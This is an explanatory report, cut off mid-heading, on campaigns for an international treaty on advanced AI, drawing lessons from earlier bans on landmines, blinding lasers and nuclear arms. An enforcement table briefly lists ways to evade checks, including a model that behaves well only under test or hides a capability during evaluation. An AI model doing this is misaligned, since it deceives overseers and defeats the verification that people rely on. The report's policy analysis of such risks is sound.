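# Campaigns for an international treaty on advanced AI, and what made earlier technology campaigns succeed

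## How treaties on technology are made, and who is campaigning for one on AI

A treaty is a written agreement that, unlike a declaration or a voluntary pledge, is binding under international law on the states that join it. Only states can join treaties, along with a few bodies they have given that power, such as the European Union. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) cannot join, but campaigns by aid workers, doctors, scientists and survivors helped bring about the international bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding laser weapons.

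Several NGOs want a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their main concerns are frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026, no treaty limits the development of either. Governments have concluded one binding treaty on AI, which deals with human rights and has not yet taken effect. That treaty's history shows how a treaty is made and how much outsiders can do at each step.

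### From an idea to a binding rule

A treaty on a new subject can begin only once the subject reaches governments' agenda. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence began at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council's Committee of Ministers named AI a priority in July 2019 and two months later set up a committee to study whether a legal instrument was feasible (Hoxtell 2025, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*). That committee recommended a binding treaty in December 2020, and a public consultation the next spring drew 260 responses.

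The next step is the negotiating mandate, a decision by states that authorises talks on a legal text and sets their aim. The ministers gave theirs in June 2022. A mandate's wording determines what negotiators are allowed to produce, and this one specified a binding agreement from the start. The EU also needed a mandate from its own member states, and Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had it in November 2022. Serious negotiations ran from spring 2023 to March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, which settled the final text but did not bind anyone to it.

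The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. A signatory declares its support and must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, as the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. A state takes on the full duties when it ratifies the treaty, formally accepting it as binding, usually after a vote in parliament. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

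A treaty enters into force once enough signatories have ratified it, and it then binds those that have. To monitor compliance, the AI convention requires each party to set up an independent oversight body at home and to report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining.

NGOs are strongest at the beginning and the end of this sequence. They can publish research and create publicity without anyone's permission, so they can push a subject onto the agenda. Getting a mandate is harder, because a government has to propose it and others have to agree. Access to the negotiation itself depends on the forum's rules. The Council of Europe admits only members and recognised observers, and a newcomer needs the consent of every member state. Javadi's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* counts 68 representatives of civil society and industry in the deliberations. However,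 negotiators kept NGOs out of the drafting group at the request of the United States. Officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group was faster and that leaks had complicated the talks. The group's papers were classified, so NGO delegates could not consult their own members about them.

Hoxtell credits NGOs with the duty to assess AI's effects on human rights and democracy, and with language on environmental impact in the explanatory report that accompanies the treaty. They lost the two biggest disputes, over companies and national security. Only governments can then adopt and sign a treaty, but NGOs can lobby parliaments during ratification. Later, they can document breaches that governments would rather not raise with one another, as the landmine campaign has done in published reports since 1999.

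### The one binding treaty on AI

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) obliges parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Negotiators included this choice to secure American participation. The US, with support from Canada, Japan and the UK, would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, while the EU wanted companies covered by default. So far Norway has chosen to apply the principles to companies directly, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU has pointed to its own AI Act.

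The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these respect international law. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted security uses included, partly so that a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on those uses. The European Commission had no mandate to agree to this.

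A less disputed exclusion may matter more than either of these to anyone worried about frontier AI. The convention does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a new model inside a company, which many of the proposed AI treaties would restrict, would normally fall under that exclusion. The convention's closest provision to a prohibition requires each party to assess whether certain uses need a ban or moratorium.

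The convention is also not in force. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. Even if the other four came in December 2026, a waiting period of at least three months means the convention could not bind anyone before April 2027. Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls this "expressive hard law", meaning law that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for signing, whereas ratifying requires parliamentary votes, legal reviews and a new body that would monitor how they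 carry out the treaty.

### Earlier campaigns and what counts as success

Seven earlier efforts provide the comparison cases. The treaty date is the year in which states agreed the text.

| Technology | Campaign start | Treaty | Did the leading powers join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Mid-1950s | 1963 | United States, Soviet Union and UK did; France and China did not |
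| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1987 | Yes, and eventually every UN member |
| Blinding laser weapons | 1989 | 1995 | Yes, though the United States only in 2009 |
| Anti-personnel landmines | 1992 | 1997 | UK and France did; United States, Russia and China did not |
| Cluster munitions | 2003 | 2008 | UK and France did; United States, Russia and China did not |
| Nuclear weapons | 2007 | 2017 | No nuclear-armed state did |
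| Autonomous weapons | 2012 | None yet | United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules |

The six treaties each took between five and thirteen years from the start of the campaign, and all are in force. The list covers well-known cases, most of which ended in a treaty, so it can't be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed.

Success can also mean different things. A campaign may obtain a mandate, a treaty, wide membership or a change in behaviour, and any of these can come without the others. The 2017 nuclear treaty legally binds dozens of states, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The three main testing powers were in the 1963 treaty from the start, but they moved their tests underground and continued. A state that never joins a treaty may still change its conduct if the technology acquires a stigma, a shared view that it is unacceptable.

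Even a mandate can be disputed, as the campaign on autonomous weapons found in November 2026. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action. States had discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons by consensus. Midway through that month's review conference, 98 states wanted a binding text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel did not, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference agreed that experts would develop "an instrument" within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International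 Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The agreement is progress after more than ten years of talks, but it falls short of the mandate that campaigners had asked for.

### The groups campaigning on AI

Stop Killer Robots, the NGO coalition behind that effort, wants new international law to ensure human control over the use of force. It is the only main AI campaign that focuses on weapons. The others are newer to treaty work and focus on frontier AI or superintelligence.

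The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), written for the institute when world leaders raised AI at the UN in September 2026, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination and asked for practical solutions. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI (ControlAI, *Superintelligent AI*). Its founder, Miotti, urges them to act without waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in 2023, seeks an international pause on training the most powerful systems. Its British branch drew hundreds of people to a protest in London in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

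The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California has studied the risks of superintelligence for more than two decades. In May 2026 it proposed a draft agreement modelled on the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty (enikos.gr, *«Stop The AI Race»*). The European Parliament has since used the same model in a resolution (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). In September 2025, three research and policy organisations (the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI) launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI behaviours and uses that they would never allow. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as have trade unions and religious groups.

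Bills in the United States and the UK would ban superintelligent AI, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September. The case for an international treaty is mostly about competition. A protester outside OpenAI's offices in November, quoted by enikos.gr, said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which itself proposes a treaty, finds the same argument in the research literature, along with two others. One is that the harms would cross borders. The other is that the supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking who is training what will probably require several countries to cooperate.

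### The case against a treaty

Portfolio reports that some experts consider the talk of extinction exaggerated and a distraction from harms that already exist, such as discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes and market concentration.

A treaty could make that last problem worse. Audits, licences and security rules carry large fixed costs, which the leading companies can absorb and a small rival may not. Scholefield and colleagues describe several proposals that would deliberately concentrate development by reserving models above a certain size for a single international laboratory. Trager (2026) points out in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for AI safety treaties. A sceptic may conclude that the leading companies do not expect a treaty to hurt them. This objection is weaker against an outright ban on superintelligence,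 which would first restrict whoever is closest to building it.

Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that regulators who act too fast constrain innovation or drive it to more permissive countries, while those who act too slowly expose people to risk. His example of acting too fast is American stem-cell research, which fell behind after a moratorium in 2001. How much a treaty would hold back medicine or science depends on what it restricts. That is awkward to define for general-purpose models, because the same system may be useful to a hospital and worrying to a security agency.

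The hardest objection to answer is that a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope at present that the United States and China will agree to binding limits on the pace of AI, and proposes an international standards body instead. Javadi thought in 2024 that the major powers might stay out of an ambitious UN treaty on AI, as the nuclear-armed states stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. He would still prefer a strong treaty with few members to a weak one, because he thinks membership can grow. That is reasonable for a weapon that a hundred armies hold, since each new member reduces the danger. But two countries are well ahead of the rest in frontier AI, and a treaty without them would not cover most of the activity it was meant to govern.

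## What campaigns ask governments to ban or control

Whether a powerful state joins a treaty depends partly on what the treaty would forbid it to do. Campaigners choose what to prohibit early, usually years before diplomats draft a text, and that choice is hard to change once a coalition has formed around it.

### How a demand is built

Campaigns name an object, such as the anti-personnel landmine, and a harm, such as the maiming of civilians long after a war has ended. They ask for either a prohibition, which bars states from doing something under any circumstances, or regulation, which allows it under conditions. Their demand also needs a boundary that an official can apply to a particular case.

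The main dispute in the landmine campaign was whether to ban mines or regulate them. States reviewing the CCW in 1995 and 1996 chose regulation, with different rules for anti-personnel and anti-tank mines, and for "dumb" mines and "smart" ones that switch themselves off. The campaign wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines and got it in the 1997 treaty, which prohibits their use, stockpiling, production and transfer. An inspector applying the CCW rules had to know how a mine worked and how soldiers had laid it. Under the 1997 treaty, simply holding anti-personnel mines is a breach, except for a small number that states may keep for training.

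A narrow demand is easier to win because each addition gives another ministry, industry or ally a reason to object. But a narrow rule is also easier to evade, since a state can often meet the same need with something just outside the definition. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers only anti-personnel mines and excludes anti-tank mines, but it forbids almost everything a state might do with the mines it covers.

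### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the standard example of a narrow demand that succeeded. Armies in about thirty countries had taken an interest in lasers since the 1960s, using them to measure distances, guide munitions and simulate combat. A strong enough beam could also destroy a tank's optical sensors or blind the crew behind them. Some officials thought blinding people was acceptable or even desirable, because it did not kill them.

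Diplomats first discussed the subject in the 1970s under the heading of future weapons, when it seemed less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland raised it again at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took it up in 1989. By 1991 the ICRC had held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects. It set out to persuade officials individually rather than starting with public protest or shaming governments.

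The main obstacle to a ban on blinding lasers was the view that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill one. The ICRC replied that the law of war had long forbidden weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Lasers blind instantly and permanently, and doctors can offer neither a cure nor a prosthesis. Because sight supplies 80 to 90 per cent of a person's sensory stimulation, experts expected blinded soldiers to suffer shock, depression and isolation. Governments would also have to support these veterans. Although the weapon was unfamiliar, everyone could imagine going blind. Human Rights Watch, an American research and advocacy organisation, presented blinding as a human rights issue and brought it to a wider public.

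Governments then argued about how far the ban should reach. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever device caused it. The United States and the UK wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind, and the American version prevailed in a closed meeting. States adopted the protocol in Vienna in October 1995. It forbids parties to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses, and it sets the threshold for blindness at a visual acuity below 20/200 with both eyes open.

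The protocol leaves states free to research, make and own blinding lasers. Armies that take feasible precautions may also go on using rangefinders, target designators and lasers that attack sensors, even if these incidentally blind someone. Military establishments could accept the protocol largely because they kept the lasers they relied on and gave up one they saw hardly any need for. The United States opposed the ban at first, but then adopted a national policy against using blinding lasers and became a leading supporter of the ban.

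Scholars call the ban on blinding laser weapons preventive because states agreed to it before any army had fielded the weapons widely, although some variants had already reached the battlefield. States acted on a medical forecast, before large numbers of soldiers had been blinded. Because the rule is narrow, its boundary depends on the designer's purpose, which an outsider cannot see. A laser that burns out a sensor can also burn a retina. This loophole would matter more if armies had a strong interest in blinding people.

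### Why autonomous weapons fit the model poorly

The campaign against autonomous weapons took much from the landmine campaign, including some of its leaders. *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) compared the two and found them similar in organisation, publicity and legal argument, but different in the weapons they targeted.

What counted as a landmine was widely understood, so states could agree to ban landmines before defining them, but there was no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Some guided munitions arguably choose their own targets after launch, while the British government reserved the term for machines with advanced cognitive abilities. Campaigners spoke of "meaningful human control", but people then disagreed about what "meaningful" meant. The landmine campaign also had photographs of victims and weekly casualty figures. In 2017 autonomous weapons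 had no known victims, and Horowitz and Macdonald thought they might even spare civilians, since machines do not tire or take revenge.

They thought military value might be the most important difference between landmines and autonomous weapons. By the 1990s the major armies had newer ways to do what landmines did. Autonomous weapons might defend against swarms of missiles, react faster than an enemy, and keep operating when radio links failed. A state that gave them up would have to trust that its rivals had done so too.

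Campaigners had argued that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the German political scientists Rosert and Sauer pointed out that this objection would no longer apply once the weapons could make that distinction. They preferred to argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity because it treats that person as an object, however accurate the weapon is.

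In a later comparison with the campaigns on landmines and blinding lasers, the same two scholars found little wrong with how the coalition organised, lobbied or supplied expertise. They thought the problems lay in its message and its forum. They argued that autonomy is a function, not a type of weapon. Engineers can add it to almost any system, and operators can switch it on for part of a mission. A drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and it leaves no characteristic wound. The phrase "killer robots" attracted press attention but also made the problem sound like science fiction. They therefore advised campaigners to replace the call for a ban on a category of weapon with a call for a duty to keep humans in control of the use of force, which would not require a list of forbidden machines.

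The campaign had already begun to move that way in a 2019 paper that included such a positive obligation. Sauer later argued in *Stepping back from the brink* that the obligation would be difficult to agree on but feasible. Two of the three objections from 2017 have also weakened. States in the CCW talks have converged on a working definition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that armed drones that can strike targets independently are already in some conflict zones.

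The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding text in November, which showed that the objection about military value still holds. A better definition can persuade undecided governments, but it gives a state that wants the weapon no new reason to renounce it.

### Red lines

Frontier AI has all three of these problems. It is a general-purpose technology without a clear boundary, it is valuable, and the worst harms that campaigners fear have not happened. Governments also disagree about the harm. Goldberg notes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that perceptions of the risk diverge sharply between developed and developing countries.

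One approach is to prohibit particular uses and behaviours of AI, but not the technology itself. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed since September 2025, takes this approach. Its organisers give examples of uses that states might prohibit, such as letting AI make nuclear launch decisions or deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human, and of behaviours, such as a system replicating itself without human authorisation. They do not endorse any specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

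That made the Call easy to sign, since people who would disagree about the list could agree that there should be one, but it postponed the hard part, which was agreeing on the list. One example would prohibit systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company that wanted such a system could authorise it itself. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from another group of scientists, IDAIS, proposed a way to make red lines easier to police. It put the burden on developers to show convincingly, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a line. An inspector would then review that evidence and would not have to catch a system crossing the line.

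To meet their end-of-2026 deadline, the organisers hoped governments would endorse initial lines at a summit in India in February and refine them at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. A UN resolution or a ministerial statement would then open the way to treaty negotiations by December. In the first six months they held six workshops in five countries, and the same six concerns came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children.

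In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines on AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. The same month, more than 27 heads of state and government signed a call to keep AI under human control. The organisers welcomed the leaders' call in CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They recalled the deadline and made their own demand more specific, asking governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until it can be done safely. Companies already set their own thresholds for this and judge whether they have reached them. The organisers want a common threshold with independent verification.

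In November governments and companies produced non-binding texts of their own. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways of shutting them down, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, 2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helps run the red lines campaign, said the text lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

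Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes this as a political appeal and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. As of early December, governments have not agreed on a list of red lines and are not negotiating a treaty that would contain one. The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline, but within a year it got senior officials using the term "red lines", which may help whoever drafts the next demand.

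### Compute caps and conditional treaties

A second approach is to set a threshold for the amount of computation, or compute, that a developer uses to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic calculation. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. It also requires specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and can be counted and tracked by authorities.

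*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), turned this into treaty language. States would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, and a future agency could lift it if it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely. A separate clause would prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute.

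The draft is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how a definition can undermine a rule. Its cap counts only 32-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in 32 bits each. Developers do most large-scale training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic because it is faster, so the cap, read literally, would miss most of the work it was meant to limit.

Other proposals set different thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list suggestions of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations for international agreements. EU law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, and a 2023 American executive order set reporting duties at 10²⁶. The highest of these figures is a hundred thousand times Miotti's lower threshold. The thresholds differ partly because their purposes differ, since a government can reasonably ask many developers for a report but would want to forbid very few projects outright.

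Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would use a compute threshold only to select which models AI safety institutes examine. These institutes are public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure that development paused. Developers would also face audits of their security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use. The proposal has no exemption for an international laboratory, and Scholefield and colleagues say it would need both the United States and China.

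This approach is regulation with a ban as a fallback, so it requires less of governments than a cap does. But it replaces the cap's crude but countable number with a judgement about risk, and the science of evaluating models is immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score considerably, and the UK's institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

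Much therefore depends on whether tests must show that a model is dangerous or developers must show that it is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. If a test is inconclusive, Righetti's approach lets the developer continue, while Miotti and Wasil's requires it to stop. Many results will be inconclusive while the science is this young, so the choice between these approaches could matter more than where the threshold is set.

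### Superintelligence and nuclear launch

A ban on superintelligence has a target that is simple to name, and it aims to prevent the gravest possible harm. The proposed bans are usually conditional. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, a petition from the campaign group Ekō, would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 uses almost the same terms, and the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act pursues the same aim through legislation.

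It is hard to define what a ban on superintelligence should cover. Inspectors can find landmines in a warehouse, but they could find a superintelligence only after someone had built it, when the ban would already have failed. It will probably also be unclear when a model qualifies, because models can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A workable ban would therefore have to restrict earlier steps, such as large training runs or research on self-improving systems. Opponents could then object that the ban forbids much more than its name suggests, while supporters would reply that restrictions on later steps would come too late to enforce.

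The narrowest demand concerns AI in nuclear operations. In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, met at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's summer residence. Their Rome Declaration called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). This resembles the laser case because anyone can picture the harm and few generals want to surrender the decision to launch. The American and Chinese presidents had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the decision must rest "with human beings alone" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

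The word "reckless" does not yet establish which uses are off limits. A program that sorts satellite images for signs of an attack does not launch weapons, but it could influence what a president believes in the few minutes available. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration a useful starting point and said governments must turn its principles into rules. Those rules would apply to some of the most secret systems that any state operates.

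The five demands differ most in what an inspector could actually check:

| Demand | What an inspector could observe | How a state or company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines on specific behaviours | Test results, incident reports, whether a shutdown works when tried | Train a model that behaves well only under test; supply the human "authorisation" that the wording requires |
| Cap on training compute | Data centres, chip sales, electricity use, cloud records | Divide a training run among sites or firms; train more efficiently; use arithmetic that the text does not count |
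| Treaty triggered by capability or risk thresholds | The same physical signs, plus evaluations and audits of the larger models | Stay just below the trigger; hide a capability during tests; dispute which risks are unacceptable |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nothing directly until it exists; large training runs and self-improvement research as warning signs | Advance in small steps and deny that any of them crosses the line |
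| Ban on AI in nuclear operations | Published doctrine and perhaps exercises, but hardly ever the software | Keep an officer who approves whatever the system recommends |

### What a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would catch

The reach of a compute boundary depends heavily on its date. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as six times its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times its tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times a threshold of 10²⁵.

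The largest American developers seldom publish how much computation they use to train their flagship models. But their data centres have grown a great deal since 2024, so those models almost certainly exceed 10²⁵ operations by a wide margin. Most university projects and models small enough to run on a phone would fall below that threshold.

Some strong models would also fall below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model five months after Llama 3.1. V3 activates only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have covered the American model but not a Chinese one of similar ability.

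Suppose that everyone's training now becomes ten times more efficient, so that a model of a given ability needs a tenth of the operations:

| Model | Operations before | Operations after | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical small model | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | Neither before nor after |
| Model as able as Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Before, but not after |
| Hypothetical much larger model | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Both before and after |

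The threshold no longer covers models that used to need between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. It still covers the developers that spend the most, who will probably use the gain to build more capable models. How much the gap matters depends on the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. A fixed threshold may work for some time if the concern is losing control of the world's most advanced system. But if the concern is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold fails as soon as a model with that ability can be trained below it.

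To cover models with the same abilities as before, the parties would have to lower the limit to 10²⁴, which would also catch developers who still use the old methods to train weaker and perhaps harmless models. They would have to keep lowering it as efficiency improved. A tenfold gain would take a little over three years if efficiency doubled every year, and about two years if it tripled.

Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. States cannot ratify amendments that quickly, so a treaty would have to let a smaller body change them. The conditional treaty gives this power to the AI safety institutes. That may be the only practical arrangement, but it means asking governments to sign without knowing what the treaty will forbid five years later.

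## How organisations form a coalition

Before a government signs a treaty, its officials will want to know who supports it at home and which other governments are likely to join. One organisation can rarely give them a convincing answer. Aid workers may know what a weapon does to people but have no contacts in a foreign ministry, and the lawyers who could draft a ban have usually never treated the wounded. A coalition brings these people together. It also has members in each country whose government has to agree, and they can vote and talk to journalists there. The coalition can also choose who makes its case, since a general may dismiss a pacifist but listen to a veteran who makes the same point.

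Coalitions have drawbacks too. Members have to consult one another, which slows decisions. To keep everyone's support, they may weaken the demand or expand it to cover every member's concerns. They also compete for donors and press attention, so after a success they can end up arguing over who deserves credit.

### The landmine campaign

Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation were American, Handicap International was French, Medico International was German and the Mines Advisory Group was British. They had come to the subject through their own work. The Mines Advisory Group cleared mines, for example, and Handicap International fitted survivors with artificial limbs. The six organisations agreed on a single demand, a total ban on anti-personnel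 mines.

In *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999), Jody Williams, the American activist who coordinated the campaign, attributes much of its success to its loose structure. The founders deliberately set up no central office or secretariat, so that members could not leave the work to headquarters. Members met regularly to agree on strategy, and they ended each meeting with a plan of steps they thought they could achieve. Beyond that, each organisation and national campaign chose work that suited its own mandate and its country's politics. German campaigners, for instance, also wanted to ban anti-vehicle mines, and they could argue for that at home without reopening debate over the campaign's common demand.

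This reduced two problems that coalitions usually have. Decisions were quicker because few of them needed everyone's agreement, and the demand was hard to dilute because it was the only thing that held the members together. Williams was describing her own campaign, though, and it had more leadership than her account may suggest. The founding groups ran a steering committee and Williams worked on the campaign full time, although neither she nor the committee could give members orders.

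Such a structure depends on members knowing what the others are doing. In its early years the campaign relied on the telephone and the fax machine, which was new enough that people answered a fax sooner than a letter. Williams rejects the popular story that the campaign succeeded because of e-mail. Campaigners did not finish switching to e-mail until well into 1996, and they dealt with governments mostly in person. Because news travelled so fast among members, the ICBL often heard of developments before governments did, and diplomats began to turn to it for information.

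The members also supplied evidence that officials could not get elsewhere. In 1991 Physicians for Human Rights and a division of Human Rights Watch reported that about one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb to a mine. Deminers could describe how long a field stayed dangerous after the soldiers left, and surgeons could describe the wounds. Survivors spoke for themselves, and one of them, Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf in December 1997.

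By the time of the prize the ICBL had more than 1,000 member organisations, and by September 1999 it had over 1,200 in 80 countries. These totals are a poor measure of effort, since a member might run a national campaign or only lend its name. The spread across countries probably mattered more. Most members were at first in the rich countries that made mines, and the campaign later expanded to the countries where mines were injuring people.

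The campaign's loose organisation did not prevent a dispute over credit. The Nobel Committee gave half of the prize to Williams and half to the campaign. Williams then quarrelled publicly with the Vietnam veterans' foundation, which had employed her, but states had signed the treaty by then.

### Why established organisations adopt some causes and ignore others

Governments already knew several of the ICBL's founding organisations and took them seriously. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the American political scientist Charli Carpenter examined how such organisations choose their causes. Campaigners had won bans on several weapons since the early 1990s but had ignored at least as many comparable ones. To find out why, the paper compared landmines and blinding lasers, which had attracted campaigns, with depleted uranium munitions and autonomous weapons, which at that time had attracted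 little serious interest.

Carpenter argues that a few highly connected organisations act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups and governments watch what these organisations do. When one of them takes up an issue, others follow, but an issue it declines looks marginal, however strong the case for it. On the academic blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter gives the example of infant male circumcision. Health workers, families and children's rights advocates in several countries have opposed it for years, but the leading human rights organisations have paid them little attention.

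Four weapons can illustrate a theory but can't really test it, so Carpenter and three colleagues went to the gatekeepers. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), they held focus groups with people who worked on human security, a field that covers arms control, human rights and humanitarian aid. Participants named five kinds of influence on what their organisations took up:

- who was proposing the issue
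- the mandate and resources of the organisation considering it
- the wider political context
- the nature of the issue itself
- relations within the network, such as whether another organisation already worked on it

When participants judged candidate issues, they mentioned the last two far more consistently than the others. A newcomer with a good argument may therefore fail because the issue seems to belong to someone else or to no one.

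Autonomous weapons soon provided another test of the theory. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why campaigners chose to fight a weapon that did not yet exist rather than drones, which already troubled the public. Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2012, and a year later the CCW's member states agreed to discuss them. This sequence fits the theory well, but drone strikes had made remote killing controversial in the same years, which may have influenced both Human Rights Watch and the diplomats.

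Established organisations have so far taken up the AI issues closest to their existing work, much as Carpenter's research would predict. In June, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asked companies and states to stop supplying AI for selecting and attacking military targets. In July, Save the Children and Amnesty joined more than 50 organisations and experts in proposing ten measures to make AI safe for children. The risk that AI could escape human control falls outside these organisations' traditional mandates, so the groups that lead on it, such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, have had to build coalitions from outside the human rights network.

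### What people have signed

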